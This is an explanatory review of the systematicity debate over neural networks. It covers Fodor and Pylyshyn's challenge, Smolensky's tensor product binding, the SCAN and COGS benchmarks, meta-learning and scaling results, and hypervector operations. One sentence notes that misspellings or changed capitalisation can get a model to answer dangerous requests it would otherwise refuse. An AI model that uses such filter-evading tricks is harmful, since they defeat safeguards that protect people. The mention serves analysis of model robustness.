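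Lormand compares van Gelder's representations to abbreviations. Suppose tiny clerks write sentences on blackboards and save space by storing them as short codes. To draw a conclusion, they expand a code into a sentence and apply a general rule to its parts. The clerks still use a language of thought, because they reason with the sentences. If they never expanded the codes, they would have to learn separately what follows from each one, and they couldn't draw conclusions from a new one.

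Two networks that David Chalmers trained in 1990 suggest a way around this. The first learned to compress sentences into vectors of a fixed length and to expand them again. The second then learned to turn the vector for an active sentence, such as "John loves Michael", into the vector for its passive form, "Michael is loved by John", without unpacking the sentence into words. It also succeeded on sentences outside its own training set.

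The letter pairs show how this can work. To reverse a pair without recovering its letters, take its vector [u, v] and compute:

[−0.80u + 0.67v + 2.07, 0.54u + 0.80v − 0.62]

For CA, this gives about [−0.4, 1.8], which is the vector for AC. The same constants reverse every other pair. Lormand's argument depends on the assumption that a vector without literal parts may look nothing like the vectors for closely related thoughts. But when the encoding is regular, a single calculation can work for all of them, without a separate stored conclusion for each one.

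Chalmers's network is a counterexample, at least for simple sentences, to the claim that general rules require unpacking. Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint still applies, because although the network learned a general transformation, nothing in its architecture guaranteed that it would.

Lormand also discusses a drinks machine, adapted from the philosopher Martin Davies, that is systematic even though its tokens have no parts in the ordinary sense. Round tokens produce coffee and square tokens produce tea. Red tokens add milk and blue ones don't. If the machine responds to shape and colour separately, and can handle round red and square blue tokens, it can also handle round blue and square red ones. Davies counted shape and colour as parts of the message, but Lormand doesn't, because a token's roundness and redness are in the same place, unlike the words in a sentence. On Davies's looser definition,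 any system that is systematic for a reason has a language of thought, so the claim that thought needs one becomes almost trivial.

On Lormand's stricter definition, systematicity without a language of thought is possible but hard on a large scale. A sentence can combine twenty words from a vocabulary the size of a dictionary, and can use the same word twice, but a token has only a few properties that can vary independently. Lormand mentions that sound might do better, since an oboe could stand for John and a trumpet for Mary, and both could fill the same room at once. He doubted that activation patterns could work this way, but vector-symbolic architectures do something quite similar by adding several vectors over the same entries.

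### Three positions on symbols and networks

The replies leave three main positions on how a symbolic description relates to a network.

The eliminative position is that symbols only loosely describe what a network does, and that an accurate account would not need them. Rumelhart and McClelland are its classic representatives, and Lampinen defends a version of it. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* quotes a connectionist description of symbolic structures as "sometimes helpful but often misleading" approximations. According to Queloz, Geoffrey Hinton has compared symbols to the luminiferous ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light but later found unnecessary. Eliminativists still accept that networks represent things.

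On the implementational position, the symbolic description is exactly right at its own level, and the network carries it out, much as transistors carry out a computer program. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the usual arguments for connectionism made sense only on this reading. Lormand also expects successful networks to implement a language of thought, but points out that it could be unlike any that researchers have designed. "Merely" implementing a symbol system could therefore involve an important discovery about what kind of system it is.

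Smolensky's position, limitivism, is that networks approximate symbol systems but never match them exactly. He compared this to the relation between quantum and classical mechanics. Classical mechanics is an excellent approximation for large objects and explains a great deal about them, but the exact laws are those of quantum mechanics. Similarly, symbolic rules can explain much of what a network does, but an exact account of each step has to describe the network's activations.

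Smolensky illustrated approximate structure with coffee, in an example that Lormand describes. Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup with coffee leaves a pattern that represents hot brown liquid touching porcelain. If the coffee is in a can, the remainder represents burnt-smelling granules, and if it is on a tree, the remainder represents brown beans hanging in the air. On Smolensky's account, coffee is represented by a family of related patterns, with no single token that appears in all of them. Lormand replies that these patterns don't represent coffee at all. He argues that each is a list of properties, such as "hot liquid" and "burnt odour", and that each property has a unit whose meaning stays the same.

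Fodor and Pylyshyn object that family resemblance isn't enough for logic. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. The inference is valid because "slower than" means the same thing each time. If its meanings were merely similar, the conclusion might not follow. A limitivist can agree that validity requires exact sameness and add that networks, and perhaps people, only approximate it.

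The positions imply different kinds of error. If a network implements symbols, its errors should resemble those of a computer that runs out of memory or has a faulty component. Under limitivism, errors should be small, graded departures from the rules that shrink as the network approaches the ideal case. On the eliminative view, there is no reason to expect errors to follow the rules closely, because the network learned from examples and the rules only summarise the result.

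### The debate since 2023

Recent defenders of the language of thought rely less on systematicity. In *The Best Game in Town* (2023), Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum list six properties of language-like representations:

- They have discrete constituents.
- Their fillers are independent of their roles, so "John" is the same whether John loves or is loved.
- They combine predicates with arguments, as sentences do.
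- They include logical operators such as "not" and "or".
- Many different kinds of inference can use them.
- Their content is abstract and not tied to sensory detail.

A representation could have some of these properties without the others. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that the properties nevertheless tend to occur together in human perception, in infants and animals without language, and in quick, automatic judgments, and that a language of thought best explains this. Their evidence gives the hypothesis a broader empirical basis than it had in 1988, when Fodor and Pylyshyn offered little more than a conjecture that animal thought is systematic. But the evidence concerns people and animals, so it doesn't settle whether an artificial network could acquire the same properties through training.

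Queloz thinks the original challenge has lost much of its force, partly because Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network in 2023 to generalise systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) disagree in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, because they found that this network struggles to learn rules even slightly outside its training distribution.

Queloz also argues that the 1988 debate drew attention away from an older and more demanding ideal. He distinguishes four senses of "the systematicity of thought":

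- a symmetry in what thinkers are able to think, as with John and Mary
- the inner structure of a single thought, whose parts can recur in other thoughts
- the degree to which a whole body of thoughts fits together
- an ideal that guides thinkers to make their thoughts fit together better

Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred that thoughts have inner structure from the fact that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". Queloz's "hard systematicity challenge" is to build networks that strive for a consistent, coherent and comprehensive body of thought that rests on a small number of general principles. Striving here means having a stable tendency to produce output that meets this standard and to correct output that falls short, which doesn't require consciousness. A chatbot fails the challenge if it contradicts itself and does nothing when a user points this out, even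 if it handles such pairs perfectly. How systematic a model needs to be depends on what people need the systematicity for.

Symbols alone wouldn't meet this challenge. A classical machine can write both P and not-P on its tape, and both will stay there unless it has a procedure for finding and resolving contradictions.

A claim about systematicity can concern a network's behaviour or its representations, and the difference matters for the original dilemma. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, a 2025 survey, argues that confusing the two has led to conflicting claims about what networks can do. Millière and Buckner consider evidence of both kinds and leave the dilemma open. They think the dispute over behaviour depends partly on whether the standard is the guaranteed competence of an ideal symbol system or the sometimes unsystematic performance of real people.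 They take studies of network internals to suggest that transformers can learn systematic operations on vectors with hidden compositional structure. They think it is still debatable whether such a transformer thereby implements a classical architecture, with a language of thought.

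## How well neural networks handle new combinations

Gareth Evans, who explained the structure of thoughts in terms of a thinker's abilities, also proposed a test for that structure. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes his toy language, which has ten names and ten predicates and therefore 100 possible sentences. One speaker might know the meanings of the 20 names and predicates, while another has memorised all 100 sentences. Nobody could tell them apart until someone introduced an eleventh name in a single sentence. The first speaker would then understand all ten sentences containing the new name, and the second only the one they had heard.

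Machine learning researchers run much the same test on neural networks. A network passes if it correctly handles new combinations of familiar parts, which researchers call compositional generalisation.

### SCAN and COGS

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, built the best-known test of this kind, SCAN. It consists of 20,910 commands in simplified English, and a network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. For example:

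jump opposite left and walk thrice → LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and were standard before transformers. They trained the networks on some of the commands and then tested whether they could translate the rest. Accuracy depended heavily on which commands were held back.

| Commands held back for the test | Best accuracy |
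|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| Every longer command that contains "turn left" as a unit | 90.3% |
| Commands that need 24 to 48 actions, after training on up to 22 | 20.8% |
| Every longer command that contains "jump" | 1.2% |

The "jump" test is the closest to Evans's. The training data included "jump" many times, but only as a command on its own. It also included commands such as "run twice" and "walk twice", yet the network failed on "jump twice". "Turn left" was easier because the network had produced that action in many contexts, as part of other commands such as "walk left".

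The network's vectors help explain the failure. The vector for "run" had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the one for "look", but the nearest command to "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15. With so little overlap, what the network had learned about running twice didn't carry over to jumping. Adding eight longer "jump" commands to the training data raised accuracy to 38.3%, and 32 raised it to 88.4%. A system with the rule "to do x twice, do x and then do x again" wouldn't have needed these extra examples.

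Even the more successful networks made odd mistakes. One that did well on "turn left" correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter command "jump right and turn left".

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) brought the test closer to ordinary English and included transformers. The network has to turn a sentence into a logical formula that states who did what. The test sentences differ from the training sentences in 21 ways. For example, "hedgehog" appears in training only as a subject, in "A hedgehog ate the cake", but the test uses it as an object, in "The baby liked the hedgehog". The networks scored 96–99% on new sentences that followed familiar patterns, but averaged only 16–35% on sentences with these differences.

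Some of that drop may come from the notation. COGS labels each person, thing or event by the position of a word in the sentence, so "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁). A network could get the meaning right and still be marked wrong for miscounting word positions. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of the format that strongly affect scores, and argues that they undermine COGS as a test of meaning.

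### Practice at learning new languages

In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported a different approach in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They kept a standard transformer but changed what it practised. Each training item was a miniature language in which some made-up words stood for coloured discs and others for operations on them. The network received a few examples and a question in one long input, along these lines:

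dax = red, fep = blue, dax blicket = red red red, fep blicket = ?

The next item gave the words new meanings, so memorising that "blicket" means "three times" was useless, and the network had to work out each word's meaning from the examples. Researchers call this meta-learning because the network practises learning. According to the paper's abstract, the results "successfully address Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge".

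Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, dispute this. They found that, ignoring which word had which meaning, 179 of 200 validation languages used a combination of operations that had already appeared among the 100,000 training languages. The network might have memorised these combinations and used the examples only to match words to operations.

They then reran the published network on the test languages, ten times per question. In the three worst languages it answered 41%, 52% and 54% correctly. In the worst one, one word meant "twice" and another meant "thrice", and the network often treated "twice" as "thrice". The only example containing "twice" applied "thrice" and then "twice" to a single disc, giving six discs. If both words had meant "thrice", the result would have been nine. The examples therefore ruled out treating "twice" as "thrice", but the network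 had to answer in one pass and could not check its answer against them.

Goodale and Mascarenhas provide a better estimate of how common such failures are than the three languages, which were chosen because they were the worst. They generated 100 random questions for one set of rules and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 of the questions correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none. On one question, accuracy ranged from 16% to 62% depending on which colour was missing from the examples of the operations, although the rules are the same for every colour.

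The network also failed outside the range of its training data, in which operations produced between two and eight discs. It couldn't learn an operation that repeated a disc nine times, or one that repeated it once. Limited memory can't explain the failure with one disc. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any operations of length four, it couldn't reliably learn to repeat something four times.

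These failures show that this kind of training doesn't reliably make a network systematic, even on tasks very close to those it practised. They don't show that a neural network can't be systematic, a claim Fodor and Pylyshyn never made. Whether people would make similar mistakes is unknown, because Lake and Baroni's human participants weren't asked these questions.

Large language models may get similar practice without anyone planning it. Russin and colleagues suggest that predicting text is a kind of meta-learning, since a model has to pick up new words and patterns from context. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that GPT-4 scored only 58% on the disc task in Lake and Baroni's tests, but GPT-4 dates from 2023 and today's models are far stronger.

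### Larger networks and more varied data

Increasing scale alone can produce compositional generalisation under the right conditions. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) built tasks from 16 modules, each a small set of network weights. Each task combines up to three modules, and the network being tested has to reproduce the combination's output. On combinations absent from training, sufficiently large networks reached an R² of 0.95 to 1.00, where 1 means perfect predictions. Results were similar whether the network received the task as a list of modules, a sentence or a few worked examples.

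Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network can approximate every mixture with a number of neurons that grows in proportion to the number of modules, whereas memorising the mixtures would take exponentially more. This difference may be why large networks find the general solution, although no one has proved that training will always lead to it. Some networks still failed on new mixtures even when they received the list of modules directly.

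The training data must include every module, and no group of modules may appear only in isolation from the rest. SCAN's "jump" test breaks the second condition, because "jump" never appears with any other word in training. Lake and Baroni, who designed the test, conceded that it might give a network too little evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. People would probably assume that it is, so the test measures a learner's assumptions as well as its ability to combine words.

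Variety also matters more than quantity in vision. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained image networks on some pairings of properties, such as colour and shape, and tested them on others. More images of the same pairings didn't help, but more colours, shapes and pairings did. With enough variety, the networks began to represent an object as the sum of a vector for its colour and a vector for its shape. Unseen pairings then follow by arithmetic:

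blue circle = blue square + red circle − red square

If a network's vectors have exactly this form, seeing each colour and each shape in two pairings is enough for it to recognise all the other pairings. Real image collections cover combinations less evenly, and even LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, has few or no examples of combinations such as "melted apple".

Some experiments have found little or no benefit from making networks larger. *COGITAO* (2025) reports no significant gain on visual puzzles when transformers grew from 1 million to 25 million parameters, with the training set fixed at 100,000 examples. That range is narrow, and even the largest of these networks is tiny by current standards.

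*What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026) found that larger transformers handle new combinations better but still fall short. The models had to turn one 6 × 6 board of digits into another with moves such as shifting a row or rotating a small block. The main test is weighted towards sequences of moves that partly cancel out, so the boards reveal less about which moves to make.

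| Problems | 0.96 million parameters | 88 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 25.8% | 79.6% |
| Main test, all problems | 16.1% | 55.3% |
| Main test, 5 to 8 moves | 1.4% | 54.3% |
| Main test, 9 to 12 moves | 0.3% | 15.8% |

Training covered sequences of up to nine moves, so length explains part of the drop in the last row but not the drop in the row above. When Qi and colleagues limited how much the moves interfered with one another, the solve rate returned to roughly the level of the ordinary test. SCAN has no such interference, because "walk" produces the same action whatever comes before it.

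### When a combination is really new

A network can pass a test on a new combination of functions without combining them. Suppose one function sorts the letters of a word and another keeps only the most frequent letter. Applying them in either order gives the same result, so a network that has learned one order can get the other right by giving the same answers.

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to give the final result of a chain of text functions, then tested them on unseen chains. Accuracy was roughly 80% when every test chain was equivalent to one in training, and almost zero when none was. With random letter substitutions, where no two chains were equivalent, accuracy was exactly zero, even for chains of only two functions.

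Transformers that learned to write out the text after each function did far better, with near-perfect accuracy on unseen chains of the same length as the training chains. Once the first result is written down, the second function is a familiar operation on text. The advantage shrank when the test chains were much longer or shorter, because the functions then appeared in unfamiliar positions.

Pruthi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model, to predict the output of computer programs. Its accuracy on unseen programs rose substantially when the training data included other programs that did the same job, but only slightly otherwise. A benchmark that counts every unseen program as a new combination would therefore overstate what the model can do.

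### Mathematics and the case for scepticism

Nobody outside the companies that build the largest language models can check which combinations the training data contain. Open mathematical problems partly avoid this difficulty, because they have no known solution to memorise. Besides the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* discusses the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The conjecture had been open for around 80 years when a general-purpose language model disproved it.

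Results like these are hard to reconcile with the view that networks can only reuse combinations they have seen. A model that produces long proofs must also make very few mistakes or catch the ones it makes. If each step of a 300-step proof has an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole proof has only about a 5% chance of being right. Formal proof checkers have confirmed some of the 2026 results, so the evidence for them isn't just that the arguments look convincing.

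A sceptic can still point out that systematicity concerns whole families of cases. A model needs only one good answer among many attempts to refute a conjecture, whereas SCAN measures how often a network fails on commands that are all about equally easy. A model could solve a famous problem and still fail on a simpler variant of another. The results in mathematics show that networks can produce new and correct combinations, but they don't rule out that networks do so unevenly.

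### What role symbols play in the results

Lampinen's view that symbols are external tools explains why writing equations down helps. It breaks a hard problem into steps that pattern recognition can handle. The result on text functions fits this view well, since writing out the intermediate text turned failure into near-perfect accuracy.

Lampinen also cites the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024, a Google DeepMind system reached the silver-medal standard after people translated the problems into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. In 2025, a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold. But the systems were a year apart and differed in more than the use of Lean, so the comparison doesn't show that removing Lean caused the improvement. Each written step also applies a familiar rule to an expression that may be new, so the network still has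 to handle small new combinations internally, which the tool view doesn't explain.

Others credit hybrids, which combine a neural network with symbolic software. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued for them, and Woydt and colleagues expect them to apply rules more consistently than networks alone. In the 2024 Olympiad system, for example, a language model guided the search, but the proof had to be valid in Lean. Because software checks the proof, mathematicians can trust it without trusting the model that wrote it. The 2025 system reasoned in ordinary language from start to finish, so a hybrid design doesn't explain its result.

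The evidence on the Jacobian and unit distance results is less clear, because the full details aren't public and the models may have used symbolic solvers to verify the results. Lampinen accepts that possibility but considers it irrelevant, because a mathematician who uses algebra software is still the one doing the thinking. A defender of hybrids could reply that the software is part of the system that solved the problem. Running the same model on the same problems with and without the software would show how much the software contributes, but not whether to count it as part of the intelligence.

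Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, argue that symbols matter mainly because they shape the problems that networks learn to solve. Language models train on sentences, programs and other data that symbolic systems help generate, so they learn to approximate those systems. This explains how a network with no built-in grammar can go beyond its examples. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a syntactic structure found in no training sentence, and language models' new sentences are generally grammatical. An approximation can also fail in strange places. For instance, a misspelling or a change in capitalisation can lead a model to answer a dangerous request it should refuse.

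Training on data from a symbolic system can't fully explain how networks handle new combinations, because SCAN's commands come from a perfectly regular grammar and the networks still failed on "jump". Griffiths and colleagues accept this, and attribute the better results since then to scale and to meta-learning, whether deliberate or as a side effect of training on text. They describe what networks approximate but not how, and expect the answer to lie between the implementational and eliminative positions.

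## The binding problem and tensor products

A network that approximates a grammar has to bind each filler to its role. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem and usually pose it about the brain. If some neurons respond to features and others to positions, the brain also has to record which feature is at which position.

### Two codes that fall short

The simplest way to encode a sentence is to add its word vectors, but this gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same code. If cats is (1, 0) and dogs is (0, 1), both sentences come to (1, 1) plus the vector for "chase". No later layer, however large, can distinguish them, because its input is the same for both. McCoy and colleagues point out that the same thing happens to 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, and to "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P".

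A network could instead have one unit for each pair of a filler and a role, such as cats-as-subject and cats-as-object. The two sentences then turn on different units, but with 50,000 words and 20 roles, the network needs a million units. The unit for cats-as-subject is also no more similar to the one for cats-as-object than to the one for teapots-as-object, so what the network learns about cats as subjects doesn't carry over to cats as objects. On the COGS sentence "The baby liked the hedgehog", the network would have to use a unit that had never been active in training. McCoy and colleagues doubt that language models work this way, because a model would have to learn an independent representation for every combination of word and position.

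### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed giving fillers and roles separate vectors and multiplying them together. The tensor product of a filler vector f and a role vector r, written f ⊗ r, is a grid of numbers. The number in row a and column b is entry a of the filler times entry b of the role. A tensor product representation is the sum of the grids for all the pairs in a structure:

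T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₖ ⊗ rₖ

In a network, each position in the grid has its own "binding unit", which multiplies the activation of one filler unit by that of one role unit.

Suppose that subject is (1, 1) and object is (1, −1), and that cats and dogs keep their vectors from above. With each grid written out row by row, the first sentence is:

cats ⊗ subject = [[1, 1], [0, 0]]

dogs ⊗ object = [[0, 0], [1, −1]]

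cats chase dogs = [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

The second sentence is:

dogs ⊗ subject = [[0, 0], [1, 1]]

cats ⊗ object = [[1, −1], [0, 0]]

dogs chase cats = [[1, −1], [1, 1]]

The same four vectors now give a different code for each sentence.

### Getting a filler back

Multiplying the first sentence's grid by the subject vector, (1, 1), recovers the sentence's subject. This takes the dot product of each row with (1, 1). The first row gives 1 + 1 = 2 and the second gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the result is (2, 0). Dividing by 2, the dot product of (1, 1) with itself, gives (1, 0), the vector for cats. The same steps with the object vector give (0, 2) and then (0, 1), the vector for dogs. This operation is called unbinding. For the second sentence, it returns dogs as the subject and cats as the object.

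The results are exact because the two role vectors are at right angles. If object were (1, 0) instead, "cats chase dogs" would be [[1, 1], [1, 0]], and multiplying by the subject vector and halving would give (1, ½), which is cats plus dogs at half strength. Smolensky calls the unwanted dogs component intrusion. Its strength relative to the right answer is the dot product of the two role vectors divided by the dot product of the wanted role vector with itself, which here is 1/2.

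Multiplying by a different vector, the role's dual, removes the intrusion completely. A role's dual vector has a dot product of 1 with that role and 0 with every other role. Here the dual vector for subject is (0, 1), and multiplying [[1, 1], [1, 0]] by it gives (1, 0), which is exactly the vector for cats. Smolensky proves that unbinding is exact whenever each role has at most one filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. At most m vectors with m entries can be linearly independent, so 20 roles need role vectors with at least 20 entries. With more roles than entries, accuracy declines gradually, and McCoy and colleagues note that it can still be high.

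Unbinding can also recover a role from the word that fills it. With the original role vectors, multiplying the grid for "cats chase dogs" by the cats vector returns (1, 1), the subject vector, so cats are the subject. For "dogs chase dogs", multiplying by the dogs vector returns (2, 0), the sum of the subject and object vectors, because dogs fill both roles.

### What the pairs have in common

The dot product of two bindings is the product of two smaller ones:

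(f ⊗ r) · (g ⊗ s) = (f · g)(r · s)

If cats and lions have similar vectors, then cats-as-subject and lions-as-subject have similar codes, and what the network learns about one partly applies to the other. But if the role vectors for subject and object are at right angles, cats-as-subject and cats-as-object have a dot product of 0, as they do with one unit per pair. With tensor products, however, unbinding either role returns the same vector for cats, so later layers have to learn about cats only once. Role vectors that overlap would let some learning carry over without unbinding, but would cause intrusion for any layer that doesn't use the dual vectors.

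Smolensky shows that most earlier schemes are special cases of this one. If every filler and every role has its own unit, the grid again needs one unit per pair. If only the roles have their own units, each column of the grid is a register that holds a copy of one filler. Distributing the fillers reduces the number of units. With 300-entry vectors for words and 20-entry vectors for roles, the grid has 6,000 units instead of a million.

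The designer still has to choose the roles, and Smolensky compares two ways to do this for strings. One uses positions, such as first, second and third. The other uses neighbours, so the "w" in "weed" has the role of standing between the start of the word and the vowel. Rumelhart and McClelland used neighbours in their model of the English past tense, which suits the task because the form of a regular ending depends on the sound before it. But neighbours can't distinguish AAA from AAAA, since both strings contain the same set of bindings. Positions are ambiguous when one grid represents two strings at once. The sum of the codes for AB and CD is identical to the sum for AD and CB, the same ambiguity as with pairs of coloured shapes. Roles such as "just before B" distinguish the pairs.

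### Nesting and what it costs

In "Mary thinks that cats chase dogs", the clause "cats chase dogs" fills the object role. Tensor products can represent this because a filler can itself be a grid. Binding the clause to the outer object role turns cats ⊗ subject into cats ⊗ subject ⊗ object, which marks cats as the subject of the clause that is the object. To recover cats, a network unbinds the outer role first and then the inner one.

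Each level of nesting multiplies the size of the code by the length of a role vector. If all vectors have 100 entries, one binding takes 100², or 10,000, numbers, two nested bindings take 100³, or a million, and three take 100⁴, or 100 million. Parts at different depths also have different sizes, so a network can't add them and needs a separate block of units for each depth. For example, Mary ⊗ subject has 10,000 numbers and cats ⊗ subject ⊗ object has a million.

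Shorter role vectors make the representation much smaller. A binary tree needs only two roles, left and right, so each role vector needs only two entries, and three levels of nesting with 100-entry fillers take 100 × 2³ = 800 numbers. The size still grows exponentially with depth, and 20 levels take about 105 million numbers. Later vector-symbolic architectures avoid this growth by using binding operations whose output is the same length as each input.

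### Are the parts really there?

Smolensky developed tensor products partly as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin argue that the reply fails. Their main objection is that the parts of a tensor product aren't actually there, so they can't cause anything and can't explain systematicity. When a classical machine writes "cats chase dogs", it also writes "cats", so a rule can respond to that token. In the grid [[1, 1], [1, −1]], the pattern (1, 0) for cats isn't in any row or column. (The role vectors do appear as rows, but only because the example gives each animal its own unit.) Only the binding units have activations, so only they can affect what happens next. Fodor and McLaughlin say that a classical constituent "can't be just imaginary", in a passage quoted by Hadley (1996) in *Connectionism,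 Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*.

They also object that a vector has no unique decomposition. The same grid, [[1, 1], [1, −1]], is also the sum of (1, 1) ⊗ (1, 0) and (1, −1) ⊗ (0, 1), which would be two different fillers in two different roles. The decomposition into cats and dogs can't be identified as the right one from the four numbers alone.

Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, replies that sentences have the same problem. "Jack loves Jill" could be split into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill", and a classical machine avoids this only because its mechanism treats spaces as boundaries. A tensor product network also has a mechanism for separating parts, which is unbinding with a particular set of role vectors. This seems right, and it means that neither kind of representation has parts independently of the system that reads it.

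Smolensky conceded more about causation than his defenders did. According to Hadley, he suggested in 1988 that the two kinds of system might differ precisely in whether their constituents are causally active. He answered that an explanation doesn't require causally active constituents. In 1992, he described the same mental representations as patterns of activity at a lower level and as symbol structures at a higher level. Only the units are causally active, but the higher-level description explains why the patterns are related so regularly and why one multiplication can extract the subject of any sentence. Guarini stresses that this description is incomplete for non-linear networks, which is why Smolensky counts as a limitivist.

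Smolensky also argued that the classical side owes an explanation too, because it "gets systematicity by assuming it". Hadley thinks this is too harsh, since the parsing algorithms a classical theory would need are easy to imagine. But he agrees that tokens for "John", "loves" and "Mary" do nothing until some algorithm recombines them, and a network is entitled to background machinery too. Guarini applies this to Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint that a network could equally well pair "John loves Mary" with an unrelated thought. That may be true of networks in general, but a tensor product network with vectors for John, Mary, loving and the three roles can build "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" by the same steps. There is still the question of why a mind would have that architecture, but the same question applies to the grammar in the classical theory.

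Hadley goes further than Smolensky and argues that the parts are causes. The vector for cats helps produce the grid, and the grid's mathematical properties produce the later behaviour, so the vector is an indirect cause of that behaviour. This argument is weak on timing, because Fodor and McLaughlin can accept that the cats vector was a cause when the network built the grid and still deny that it is present when the network draws an inference from the grid.

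Changing the role vectors makes literal presence look less important. If subject is (1, 0) and object is (0, 1), the grid for "cats chase dogs" becomes [[1, 0], [0, 1]]. Its first column is the vector for cats and its second is the vector for dogs, so each filler is physically present in its own register. Smolensky points out that if every unit just computes a weighted sum, networks with registers and networks with fully distributed codes behave the same way, except in how damage and learning affect them. It would be odd if the fillers were causes in one network and imaginary in the other when both produce the same outputs. Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that the second network is then really a symbol system, which is the other half of their dilemma. The equivalence also fails for non-linear units, which most real networks have.

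The exchange went on for years. Smolensky's reply was sixty-seven pages long, and McLaughlin's *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture* (1997) offered only a partial response for lack of space.

### What evidence would decide it

Editing a network's activations is a more direct test than arguing about presence. To change the subject of "cats chase dogs" without touching the object, add (dogs − cats) ⊗ subject to its grid:

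[[1, 1], [1, −1]] + [[−1, −1], [1, 1]] = [[0, 0], [2, 0]]

The result is the code for "dogs chase dogs". If a network then behaves as it would when given that sentence, and the same edit works with other verbs and objects, then the filler of the subject role affects its behaviour. McCoy and colleagues report edits of this kind in a language model, such as moving "clever" from the subject to the object.

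Editing the grid is also a way to test rival decompositions. Removing (1, 1) ⊗ (1, 0) from the original grid leaves [[0, 1], [0, −1]], and unbinding the subject from that gives (½, −½), which isn't the vector for either animal. Both decompositions add up to the original grid, but only one predicts sensible behaviour after an edit.

A successful edit wouldn't show whether the network implements a classical system. Researchers would also need to know whether it regenerates separate vectors for cats and dogs before it produces a conclusion. If it always does, it resembles Lormand's clerks, who expand their abbreviations before they reason. If it turns one grid directly into another, as Chalmers's network did with active and passive sentences, it responds to structure without regenerating the parts. Whether those parts count as "really present" would then depend on whether one accepts Lormand's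 strict definition of a part or Davies's looser one.

A network's errors could show whether it implements symbols exactly or, as Smolensky holds, only approximates them. Under the intrusion formula, a network that unbinds with the role vectors themselves will mix up the fillers of roles whose vectors are similar, and more so as the overlap grows. A symbolic description has no measure of how similar "subject" is to "object", so it gives no reason to expect that pattern.

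## How hypervectors are combined

A tensor product grows with every level of nesting. Vector-symbolic architectures instead use hypervectors, which are long vectors that all have the same fixed length, typically 1,000 to 10,000 entries. Keeping the length fixed introduces some noise. The noise stays manageable because two random vectors with that many entries are almost certain to be nearly at right angles.

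### Random vectors are nearly orthogonal

Suppose a system gives each symbol a vector of D entries and sets each entry to +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. The dot product of two such vectors adds up D products, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal chance, so the sum has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √D. Each vector has length √D, so the cosine is the dot product divided by D. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√D, which is 0.01 for D = 10,000.

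*Hyperdimensional Computing* (Kanerva, 2009) gives the probability that random 10,000-bit vectors lie within a given distance of each other. When the distances are converted to cosines, fewer than one random vector in a million has a similarity above 0.048 to a given vector, and fewer than one in a billion exceeds 0.06. Among a million random vectors, the chance that any two have a cosine beyond ±0.1 is less than one in a billion. A program that needs a new symbol can therefore draw a vector at random without checking it against the existing ones.

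The same geometry makes hypervectors tolerant of damage. If a third of a vector's entries flip, its cosine with the original is still 1/3, about 33 standard deviations above the mean for unrelated vectors.

### Bundling, binding and permutation

Three operations build structures from these vectors. They are simplest in multiply-add-permute, a system that Ross Gayler introduced in 1998.

Bundling adds hypervectors together. The sum of k random vectors has a cosine of about 1/√k with each of them, which is 0.58 for three vectors and 0.1 for a hundred. The sum can represent a set because it resembles its members and nothing else. Subtracting a known member removes it exactly. Some systems turn the sum back into a list of +1s and −1s by keeping only the sign of each entry. With three vectors, this lowers the cosine from 0.58 to 0.5, and subtraction is no longer exact.

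Binding is entrywise multiplication, written ⊙ here. Four entries are enough to show it:

a = [1, −1, −1, 1]

b = [1, 1, −1, −1]

a ⊙ b = [1, −1, 1, −1]

The result has a dot product of 0 with both a and b. In four dimensions this happens only for some choices of vectors, but with 10,000 random entries the result is almost always nearly orthogonal to both. Multiplying by a again returns b exactly, because every entry of a squares to 1. Binding also preserves similarity between vectors, since a ⊙ c and b ⊙ c are exactly as similar as a and b. It distributes over bundling, so one multiplication acts on every term of a sum.

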